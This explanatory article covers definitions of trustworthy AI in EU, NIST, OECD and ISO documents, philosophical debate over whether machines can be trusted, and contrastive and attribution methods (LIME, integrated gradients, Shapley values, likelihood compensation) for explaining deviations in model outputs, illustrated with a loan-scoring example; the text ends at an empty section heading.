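# Trustworthy AI: explaining deviations in model output, and what regulation requires

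## What is trustworthy AI?

Trustworthy AI is the goal of building and running artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and companies use the phrase for qualities such as accuracy, robustness, fairness, explainability and respect for the law. Researchers also use it for the technical and legal work of achieving those qualities. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, could not trace who coined the term, but links its spread to draft ethics guidelines that a European Union expert group published in December 2018. Within about three years, policymakers in the United States, China and the EU were building on it in legislative proposals.

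A loan application illustrates these qualities. Suppose a woman asks her bank for €15,000. A model uses her income, debts, years in her current job and payment history to estimate a 12% chance that she will default. The bank lends only below 10%, so the software refuses her. She might ask which facts about her pushed the estimate over the limit. She might ask whether the result is stable, meaning that the model would have given much the same figure last month, or if she had rounded her income down by ten euros. She might ask whether the model is fair or whether, among applicants who would have repaid, it rejects women more often than men. And she might ask whether the law allows the bank to decide this way.

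An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The bank could give her an accurate reason for its decision, such as her short time in the job, and the decision could still be discriminatory. A stable model can return the same wrong answer every time. But the questions are connected in practice. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web guide to the EU law of that name, argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the system disadvantaged someone unfairly. The guide classes credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan as a high-risk use of AI. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, put credit decisions first in its list of the everyday banking uses of AI that examiners should evaluate.

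### Models and explanations

A predictive model is a procedure that takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. The bank's model is a function f that takes an applicant's characteristics x₁, …, xₙ and returns f(x₁, …, xₙ), here 0.12. Developers usually choose a general form for f with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training program that sets those numbers so that the estimates fit the records of past borrowers. The bank then applies the same function to new applicants, assuming they resemble past borrowers. The estimate is separate from the decision, because the bank chooses the 10% limit itself. An applicant might accept the 12% estimate but object to the limit.

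Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the same description. They produce an answer piece by piece, each time estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. For example, a scorecard might start every applicant at 5%, add four percentage points for less than two years in the job and add three for a missed payment. An applicant to whom both apply gets 12%, and she can check the sum herself. A black-box model is one whose user cannot follow the workings. Some models are black boxes because the bank or its supplier keeps the workings secret, a problem that publishing the code would solve. Others are too complicated to follow even when anyone may look at the code, such as a neural network that combines the inputs through millions of parameters.

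An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output. For the scorecard, the sum is the explanation. For a black-box model, someone has to produce the explanation afterwards with a separate method, such as changing one input at a time and recording how the estimate changes. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation, and unlike the scorecard's sum, it can be wrong about the model.

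### What the official definitions count

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 members, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, after the draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The guidelines set out seven requirements, most of which apply readily to the loan. Human oversight means that somebody at the bank can intervene. Robustness requires accurate, reproducible results and a fall-back plan. Data governance covers the quality of the borrower records and the bank's right to use them. Transparency means that the applicant should know she is dealing with an AI system and should get an explanation suited to her level of expertise. Accountability includes audits and a way for her to seek redress. The group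 tested a checklist with outside organisations during 2019 and published the final version, a self-assessment tool known as ALTAI, in July 2020.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, wrote its own account of trustworthy AI under a 2020 act of Congress. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and applies to every sector. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST names seven characteristics and, unlike the EU group, arranges them. Being "valid and reliable" is the base, because all trustworthiness requires it, and being "accountable and transparent" relates to all the others. A loan model that predicts default badly is therefore not trustworthy, however well the bank explains it. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, and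 warns that the characteristics can conflict.

NIST also separates three ideas that the EU group puts under transparency. For NIST, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. For the applicant, these would be, roughly, the record that the model scored her at 12% on a certain day, the way it combined her data, and what a 12% risk means for her request. This sense of "interpretability" differs from the one above, which is common in machine learning, so readers who move between policy documents and technical papers have to check which sense is meant.

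The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019 and amended them in May 2024. These principles overlap heavily with the other two lists.

| Quality | EU expert group | NIST | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety |
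| Explanation | Part of transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Part of the principle on human rights |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Part of the principle on human rights |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic | Part of the principle on human rights |
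| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Lawfulness | One of the three components | No separate characteristic | Part of the principle on human rights |
| Status, December 2026 | Not revised | Version 1.0 current, revision under way | Amended text of 2024 |

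The international standards bodies ISO and IEC instead define trustworthiness, in their 2022 vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. The bank expects few defaults and the applicant expects a fair hearing, and a model might satisfy only one of them. NIST takes several of its working definitions from the same vocabulary. Accuracy is the closeness of an estimate to the true value, or to a value accepted as true. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". The applicant's question about stability is partly about reliability and partly about robustness.

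The largest disagreement in the table concerns law. The EU group requires a trustworthy system to be lawful, whereas NIST, which writes for organisations in every sector, does not list lawfulness. None of these documents is binding, but the AI Act is binding for the uses it covers, and the European Commission says the Act aims to foster trustworthy AI.

NIST's list may also change soon. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says version 1.0 is being revised, and in April 2026 it added a concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure. It had not released a revised framework by December 2026. NIST also still lists the framework on its general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it renamed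 in September 2026 after the current administration's term for all AI. Such an instruction affects the parts of the list that concern society, where governments disagree about what a good system should do and for whom, but not the definition of accuracy.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

All these lists describe what a system, or the organisation around it, should be like. Trust is an attitude that people can have or lack whatever the system is like. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust belongs to the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever she trusts. An influential definition by Mayer and colleagues (1995) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that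 the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not she can monitor or control them.

Reliance is a form of behaviour, so a loan officer who refuses an application because the model's figure is over the limit relies on the model, whatever she thinks of it. According to Baltes and colleagues, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. The definition from psychology is looser because it requires only a willingness to accept a risk, which a person can have before taking it.

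In that looser sense, trust, reliance and trustworthiness can occur separately. One officer at the bank thinks the model is crude but relies on it anyway, because her manager counts the files she closes each day. A colleague trusts the model but has no occasion to rely on it, because he works on business loans, for which the bank does not use it. A model can also be trustworthy without anyone trusting it or relying on it. It may be accurate and fair, and the bank may test it regularly and correct its mistakes, but the staff ignore it because they remember a bad earlier system. It is more dangerous when officers trust and follow a model whose accuracy collapsed months ago.

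Some research confuses trust with reliance. Baltes and colleagues reviewed studies of AI programming assistants and found authors who treated trust as the rate at which programmers accept the assistant's suggestions. GitHub, which sells the assistant Copilot, reported in February 2023 that Copilot wrote 46% of its users' code on average. That figure measures reliance, since a programmer may accept a suggestion because a deadline is near, and many programmers who use these tools distrust their accuracy. A high level of trust would not be good in itself either, because the generated code may contain security flaws. Even trust that matches a system's quality may rest on poor evidence, which matters a great deal to theories of justified trust.

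### Is a machine the kind of thing one can trust?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU expert group, attacked its guidelines in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* the week they were published. In passages reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". He also made the political complaint that the talk of trust was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as decoration for an investment strategy. He nevertheless thought the guidelines were the best text in the world on their subject. Freiman rightly separates the political complaint from the conceptual one, because industry could have had too much influence over an idea that is still coherent.

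Metzinger's own argument about the concept is that good, robust AI lets an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically to greater effect. This seems right, since a lender bent on exploiting desperate borrowers would benefit from an accurate model of who defaults. But it shows only that a good machine does not make its owner good. The stronger claim, that trusting a machine makes no sense, rests on an older philosophical literature, which Freiman sets out. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Karen Jones later described a trustworthy person as one who, when others count on her to do something, treats that as a reason to do it. A model that predicts loan defaults does not treat anything as a reason. If it wrongly refuses the applicant, it harms her, but it does not betray her in the way a bank manager who had promised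 her a fair hearing might.

Mark Ryan developed this into a systematic argument in 2020, which Freiman also recounts. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. In the first, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, which AI does not have. In the second, it means holding them to a moral commitment, but AI cannot bear moral responsibility. In the third, it means calculating how they will probably behave. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan considers such a calculation only reliance, and he proposes the term "reliable AI" instead. Michele Loi had made a similar point during the consultation on the EU draft. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, Loi asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the word applies to the AI, the people behind it or both.

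Trust in AI is usually explained as trust in the people behind it. In an example Freiman takes from Gloria Origgi, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Likewise, "I trust the bank's model" is shorthand for trust in the bank, the firm that built the model and perhaps the regulator. Joanna Bryson agrees that trust applies to people, but argues that they have no need to trust the AI itself if they can trace responsibility to humans. Complex institutions already keep records of who did what, and carmakers answer for accidents with the autonomous cars they build. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong accept talk of trust in AI only if "AI" means a socio-technical system, that is, the software together with the people who make and run it. They are wary of "trustworthy" as a ready-made label for products, and think trust should ultimately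 go to the democratic and political culture around those products.

Other writers reject the premise. Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel point out that people speak of trusting things that are not human beings, such as a guide dog, a prosthesis or an institution. The examples are not equally strong. A guide dog responds to its owner and an institution can make and break promises, so either could meet something like Jones's condition. The prosthesis is most like a default model, but a defender of the older view can say that the wearer only relies on it.

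Metzinger himself later came close to the usual reply. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, written for Tagesspiegel Background with Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the expert group, he repeated that there are fundamental problems with calling a technology trustworthy, rather than the people who use it. Yet the two called the EU's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". The dispute is only about trust in the technology, and the expert group had never limited the word to machines. On Ryan's reading, it named three possible objects of trust: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the socio-technical system as a whole.

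Freiman thinks the choice of words still matters, because people who call a machine trustworthy may start to treat it as responsible, and then nobody is held accountable for the damage. Telling an applicant that "the system decided" is a minor example. Freiman expects people to keep using the phrase despite philosophers' objections. It does less harm if trustworthiness covers the qualities of both a system and the people who run it. To judge the bank's system in that sense, the applicant would need to know how often the model is wrong about people like her, who at the bank is responsible for it, whether they would correct a mistake, and what the bank stands to gain if they don't.

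## What would it mean to explain a deviation in a model's output?

A deviation is a difference between an output and a reference point, the value or behaviour that someone takes as the standard. A 12% estimate might be high for the bank's applicants yet identical to last month's figure for the same woman, so a request to explain a deviation is incomplete until someone names the reference point. The table lists six reference points, where f(x) is the model's output for an applicant with characteristics x.

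| Reference point | The deviation | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome, y | f(x) − y | The model gave a borrower a 3% risk, and he defaulted |
| The model's average output | f(x) − the average of f over all applicants | She gets 12%, and the average applicant gets 7% |
| The model's past behaviour | f(x) today − f(x) last month | The same application got 8% last month |
| The output for another group | The average of f over one group − its average over another | Women with similar finances average 9%, men 7% |
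| The output for a nearly identical input, x′ | f(x) − f(x′) | With ten euros more income on the form, she would have got 9% |
| The specification, s(x) | f(x) − s(x) | The bank ordered a model that ignores marital status, but her estimate changes with it |

In the talk *Attributing anomalies from black-box predictions*, IBM researcher Ide defines the deviation as the prediction minus the observed value. This works well for a building's energy use, which a meter records soon afterwards. It works less well for loan defaults. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so the observed value is 1 or 0, and an estimate of 3% always differs from it. The bank can judge whether 3% was a bad estimate only by looking at a large number of borrowers. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

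People who haven't deliberately chosen a reference point are most likely to use the model's average output. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) studied methods that give each input an attribution score, which measures how much that input contributed to an output. In practice, these scores usually add up to the difference between the output and the model's average output. An output can differ from the average without being a mistake, since some applicants really are riskier than average.

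A single output may not show that a model deviates from its specification. Merrick and Taly describe a toy model that advises a removals company on whom to hire. The company needs good lifters, but the model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who lifts well, it gives the same answer as a correct model, and only its answers for other people reveal the fault. Whether an output deviates also depends on whose specification is used. In an imagined dialogue in Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a user asks an image classifier why it did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and is told that its function is only to classify arthropods. The output differs from what the user had in mind, but not from what the designers intended.

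### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton pointed out in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that a cause can answer one such question but not another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine and another country with the same drought does not. The Indian government's failure to store enough food might explain that difference.

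Lipton's rule is to look for a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case it is compared with. If Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not, Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference only if Jones did not also have untreated syphilis. Lipton used this example against the philosopher David Lewis, who asked only for a cause of the event that would not have caused the alternative. Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes Lewis's test even when both men had syphilis. Lipton is surely right about that case, but he did not say how much each difference explains when two cases differ in several respects, as real cases usually do.

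Miller brought these ideas to AI in a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Following Lipton, he calls the event that happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. People usually leave the foil unstated and expect the listener to infer it, but software is bad at making that inference.

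The scorecard from the loan example shows how the foil changes the answer. The woman's 12% was the starting 5% plus four points for her short time in the job and three for a missed payment. Her neighbour also changed jobs last year but has never missed a payment, so he gets 9% and a loan. The bank refused her rather than him because of the missed payment. Her brother has missed a payment but has had the same job for ten years, so he gets 8% and a loan. The bank refused her rather than him because of her short time in the job. Both answers are correct, but neither would answer the other question.

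Philosophers disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are, and thinks older theories could handle contrasts anyway. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a compatibilist view on which the dispute is merely about language. The disagreement matters little for deviations, because a deviation is a difference from something, so an explanation of one must be contrastive even if other explanations need not be.

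There is also some evidence that contrasts help in practice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested contrastive explanations on programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. They were much shorter than the full explanations, and their median length did not grow as the full ones got longer. The paper warns that the foil must match what the user expected, and suggests letting the user state it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) predicted the foil instead. In its experiment, 628 people had to recommend exercises. Participants who saw how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make improved their own skill at the task more than those who saw only reasons for the AI's choice. Predicted foils also did better than random ones, but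 that difference was only marginally significant.

### One applicant, opposite reasons

In the scorecard example, a new foil brings a different fact to the front. It can also turn a fact that counted in someone's favour into one that counted against them. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, built a deliberately simple case to show this. A lender computes a score, where higher is better:

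score = 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings

A customer with wages of 40 and savings of 35, in arbitrary units, scores 90. The comparison group is customers who repaid, whose average wages of 75 and savings of 60 give a score of 165. Because the formula is a weighted sum, each input's contribution to the difference is its weight times its distance from the group's average. Wages account for about 58 of the 75 points and savings for about 17, so low wages are the main reason for this customer's low score.

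Comparing the same customer with everybody gives a different result. Most customers in the example defaulted, and defaulters average only 25 in wages and 40 in savings. If four in five defaulted, the overall averages are 35 and 44. Compared with those averages, wages add about 8 points to this customer's score, and savings take away 6. (The paper lists savings before wages in each pair of numbers, but its results follow only with the order used here.) A customer who wants to know how to get a loan needs the comparison with people who repaid, because the comparison with everybody would suggest that wages were a strength.

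Woźnica and colleagues found something similar in a real credit dataset. They picked an applicant who had defaulted although the model had given him a middling score. When he was compared with all applicants, or with those who repaid, his monthly income mattered most. When he was compared with other defaulters, his income mattered less than his late payments and the share of his available credit he was using, and the contribution of this last factor changed sign. The bank needs the comparison with defaulters to understand why the model did not flag him.

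The effect is sometimes smaller. Merrick and Taly examined a model, trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club, that gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for a loan. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, who averaged 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, those three factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11, so an applicant told only the main reason would have received the same explanation in both cases.

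American rules on credit refusals let the lender choose whom to compare the applicant with. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system may pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and an applicant who does not know which one the lender used cannot tell what her reasons mean.

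### Where a deviation comes from

When a prediction differs from the recorded outcome, the model may be wrong, the case may be unusual, or the record may be wrong. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, found examples of both a wrong model and a wrong record when they studied an older program that answered questions about pictures. They used a second program to search for rules that predicted the first program's errors. The model was at fault on questions that began with "what" and mentioned a letter. It got 82.7% of them wrong because it could not read text in images.

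Another rule covered questions about where a piece of fruit was, and the model's error rate on those was 80%. But many of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. Asked where an apple was, the model answered "table", while the scorers had marked "on desk" as correct. Full marks required an exact match with at least three of ten human answers. Gao and colleagues blamed the scoring, not the model. Because the two rules had nearly equal error rates, the researchers had to look at the pictures to tell which rule had found a fault in the model. The equivalent at the bank would be a borrower listed in the files as a defaulter because a clerk entered his payments under the wrong account.

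Ide's talk gives two examples of unusual cases. One patient's diabetes had progressed much less than the model predicted, and the input that contributed most to the deviation was his body mass index. He was overweight but healthy. In the other example, a house sold for far less than its size and neighbourhood implied, and was probably a bargain. Both deviations reveal something about the patient or the house, and a developer who changed the model to fit them would probably make it worse. Some unusual cases are also due to chance. If a model correctly gives each of a hundred borrowers a 12% risk of default, about twelve will default, and their files may look no different from the others.

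It can be hard to separate an unusual case from a wrong model. Ide also analysed an office-style pattern of energy use in which some days that looked like weekends turned out to be holidays. The model's inputs included the day of the week but no list of holidays. A single holiday is an unusual case, but holidays come every year, and a developer who knows this but leaves them out has built a model with a predictable fault.

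### What a good explanation has to do

A good explanation of a deviation starts by stating what the output is being compared with. Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking should choose this comparison deliberately rather than accept a default. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

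An explanation should also identify a cause. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses a test from the philosopher James Woodward, by which a factor helps to explain an output if changing that factor, under suitable conditions, would change the output. A factor fails this test if it is correlated with the output only because something else influences both. Many attribution scores do not make this distinction. In Merrick and Taly's hiring example, the model uses only the applicant's sex, and 90% of applicants are men. A man who lifts well gets a score of 1, which is 0.10 above the average. One version of SHAP, a popular attribution method, splits that 0.10 equally between his sex and his lifting ability, because all the good lifters in the data are men. Anyone checking the model for discrimination would wrongly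 conclude that it also considers lifting ability.

Whether that split is a mistake depends on what the person wants to explain. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither way of treating correlated inputs is right in general. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same choice between attribution scores that credit only the inputs the model uses and scores that share credit with correlated inputs. An auditor needs the first kind because she is investigating the model. A researcher interested in patterns among applicants may prefer the second, although a correlation in the data does not establish causation.

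Explaining the model is different from explaining the world. "The scorecard adds three points for a missed payment" explains the woman's estimate completely, but not why people who miss payments default more often, which might be because illness or unemployment causes both. The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to explain only the model. They must disclose the factors they actually scored, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The distinction matters to anyone who acts on an explanation. If the model counts recently opened accounts, an applicant can lower her estimate by waiting before she opens another, but she may be no more likely to repay.

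An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. Researchers have ways to test this. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might work better than the true cause. Such an explanation may benefit whoever wants the trust, but it leaves the user less able to notice the model's next mistake.

Finally, people should be able to learn from an explanation what to check or change. Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many that also make the car run normally, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Gao and colleagues had an explanation they could act on. They sent the questions that required reading to a second system that could read text, and accuracy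 on the main test rose from 69.64% to 69.82%, a small gain partly because fewer than 4% of the questions were of that type. By contrast, the CFPB's commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so the applicant has to guess the direction of the problem.

Explaining a deviation does not by itself excuse it. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which is an argument that the decision was good. A bank might truthfully tell a self-employed man that the model overestimated his risk because the bank's records contained hardly any self-employed people. That is a good explanation because it identifies a cause the bank can fix. Whether it also excuses the bank depends on other facts, such as whether the bank knew about the gap in its records and whether anyone looked at the man's file before refusing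 him.

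## Why did the prediction miss in this case?

When a prediction misses, the deviation to explain is the large gap between the model's output, f(x), and the true outcome, y. Anomaly attribution scores each input for its share of responsibility for that gap. Ide (2024), in *Explaining what went wrong*, gives the example of a building owner who sees a large difference between forecast and actual energy use, suspects the air conditioning and asks IBM for advice. The analyst has the weather, the date, the forecasts and the meter readings, but not the forecasting formula or its training data.

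*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls a model in this position "doubly black-box" and describes the task as an inverse problem. Running the model forwards, from inputs to prediction, takes one query. Working backwards from the gap to the inputs is harder, because many changes to a dozen inputs would account for the same gap. Any method has to add a rule for choosing among those changes, and that rule partly determines which input is blamed.

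### Three ways to score an input

A model with two inputs is enough to compare the methods. Let f = 10 + 2a + b, where a and b vary independently and both average 0. In this case, a = 1 and b = 0, so the prediction is 12.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near the case with a weighted sum. The software draws about a thousand random points z around x, computes the model's output at each, and finds the intercept β₀ and the slopes β₁, …, β_M (one for each of the M inputs) that minimise

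average of [f(z) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_M z_M]² + ν(|β₁| + … + |β_M|)

The squared term measures how badly the weighted sum fits the model. The term with ν, a strength that the user sets, pushes small slopes to zero, which keeps the list of reasons short. LIME uses the slopes as scores. With ν close to zero, it gives a score of 2 to a and 1 to b, which are the model's coefficients.

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, measures a change from a baseline x⁰, a set of "default" input values. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the case and adds up how much each input's movement raises the output:

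IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ taken at the point x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰). From the baseline a = b = 0, a gets 2 × 1 = 2, and b gets 1 × 0 = 0 because its value is the same at both ends of the line.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko brought it to machine learning in 2010. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S keep this case's values and all the others vary as they do in the data. Then

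SVᵢ = (1/M) × Σₖ {average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S of k other inputs}, for k = 0, …, M − 1

To score input i, we reveal the case's inputs one at a time, record how much the expected output changes when i is revealed, and average that change over all possible orders. In the example, the expected output is 10 before any input is revealed. Revealing a raises it to 12, whether or not b is already known, and revealing b changes nothing. The scores are therefore 2 for a and 0 for b, and they add up to the prediction minus the average output.

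The number of sets grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 53,248 combinations for a model with 13 inputs, which took about an hour per case on a laptop. Most software, including SHAP, approximates the value by sampling.

### Why the outcome drops out

None of these formulas contains y. Idé and Abe prove that applying them to the gap, F(x, y) = f(x) − y, instead of to the prediction leaves every score unchanged. For a given case y is a constant, so subtracting it moves the whole function up or down without changing its shape.

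Subtracting y from the model's output does not change the attributions in any of the three methods. Integrated gradients uses only slopes, and y does not depend on xᵢ, so f(x) − y has the same slope with respect to xᵢ as f(x). LIME now fits f(z) − y, but the intercept β₀ absorbs the constant, so the best slopes do not change. In the Shapley value, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) both fall by y, so their difference does not change.

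So the Shapley scores in the example are (2, 0) whether the outcome was y = 15 and the prediction was three too low, or the outcome was y = 9 and the prediction was three too high. At the bank, two identical borrowers with a 3% estimate have the same Shapley scores even if one defaulted and the other repaid.

A companion paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), defines a method as deviation-agnostic if its scores for (x, y) equal its scores for (x, y + Δ) for any Δ. It also shows that the three methods are closely related. Integrated gradients, averaged over all possible baselines, match Shapley values up to the second-order terms of a power series, and LIME's slopes arise in the limit as the baseline approaches the case.

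The theorem covers the difference f(x) − y, but not every measure of error. Shapley values for the squared error, [f(x) − y]², do depend on the outcome. In the example, with a = b = 0 as the only comparison, the score for a is −16 when y = 15, because moving a from 0 to 1 cuts the squared error from 25 to 9. When y = 9, the score is +8, because the same move raises the squared error from 1 to 9. These scores still depend on the choice of baseline, and b scores zero in both cases. But they show that the trouble comes from both the methods and the quantity people usually apply them to.

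### Likelihood compensation

In 2021, Idé and his colleagues proposed an alternative that holds the outcome y fixed and looks for a small correction to the inputs that would have made y likely. Each input's score is the correction made to it.

The method needs a probability for each outcome, which a black-box model does not supply. Idé and Abe therefore assume that outcomes are normally distributed around the prediction with variance σ². They estimate σ² from the model's errors on other cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble this one. An outcome far in the tail of this distribution counts as an anomaly.

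Next comes the search for the correction δ = (δ₁, …, δ_M), which minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2)(δ₁² + … + δ_M²) + ν(|δ₁| + … + |δ_M|)

The fraction measures how unlikely the outcome remains after the correction. If the model is usually imprecise in such cases, σ² is large and a gap of a given size leads to a smaller correction. The squared penalty, with strength λ, keeps the corrected inputs close to the real ones. The penalty on absolute values, with strength ν, sets minor corrections to exactly zero. Idé and Abe use both because the absolute penalty alone tends to pick one of several correlated inputs at random.

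Because f is a black box, the software estimates its slopes by changing each input slightly and recording how the output changes. It starts with δ close to zero, takes a small step that lowers the total, sets to zero any correction too small to outweigh the ν penalty, and repeats. If the penalties are negligible, it stops when the corrected prediction matches the outcome or, if no nearby inputs would produce that outcome, at a point where the model's output is flat. The user normally rescales the inputs beforehand so that one unit of each equals one standard deviation.

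In the example, take σ² = 1, λ = 1 and ν = 0. For y = 15 the expression to minimise is

½(3 − 2δₐ − δ_b)² + ½(δₐ² + δ_b²)

and the minimum is at δₐ = 1, δ_b = 0.5. The corrected inputs are a = 2 and b = 0.5, for which the model predicts 14.5. The correction closes most of the gap of three but not all of it, because the squared penalty makes the last half unit too expensive. For y = 9 the answer is (−1, −0.5), and the corrected prediction is 9.5. Unlike the Shapley scores, these change with the outcome.

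In *Explaining Anomalies of Black-Box Regression Function*, Idé translates a positive score for temperature as "your temperature was too low for" the observed outcome. He also describes the score as the deviation measured horizontally. On a graph with the input along the bottom, the usual deviation is the vertical distance from the observed point to the model's curve, and the score is the horizontal distance.

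### A correction is not a cause

The worked example also exposes a limit. In any linear model without the ν penalty, the correction to input i is

δᵢ = wᵢ × [y − f(x)] / (λσ² + w₁² + … + w_M²)

where wᵢ is the input's coefficient. The size and direction of the miss affect all the corrections equally, while the split between inputs follows the coefficients. In the example, a always gets twice the score of b, no matter what happened.

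Suppose a broken sensor recorded b as 0 when its true value was 3, and the outcome was 15, exactly what the model would have predicted from the true value. The error comes entirely from b, but likelihood compensation gives a score of 1 to a and only 0.5 to b. Adding a sparsity penalty with ν = 1 makes this worse, because b's score falls to 0 while a's stays at 1. A wrong reading of b, a wrong reading of a and a factor missing from the model could all leave the same x, y and f, so no method that has only x, y and f can tell which of them caused the error. In a nonlinear model the slopes differ from case to case, which makes the split between a and b less mechanical, but the information needed to identify the cause is still missing.

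A correction is not advice either. The overweight patient's diabetes had progressed less than the model predicted, and by Idé and Abe's scores, this outcome would have been normal under the model if he had been thinner. They suggest that such scores show how to change things for the better, but that seems wrong here. His disease had already turned out better than expected, and the calculation holds the outcome fixed, so it doesn't estimate how losing weight would affect him.

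Ide is more careful in his 2024 talk, where he tells analysts that they cannot definitively pinpoint the root cause of a gap like the building owner's because too many factors are unknown. He recommends attribution as probably the safest option. Later in the talk he credits likelihood compensation with pinpointing the root cause in the building, but his earlier warning is a better guide to what the scores mean.

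### What the experiments found

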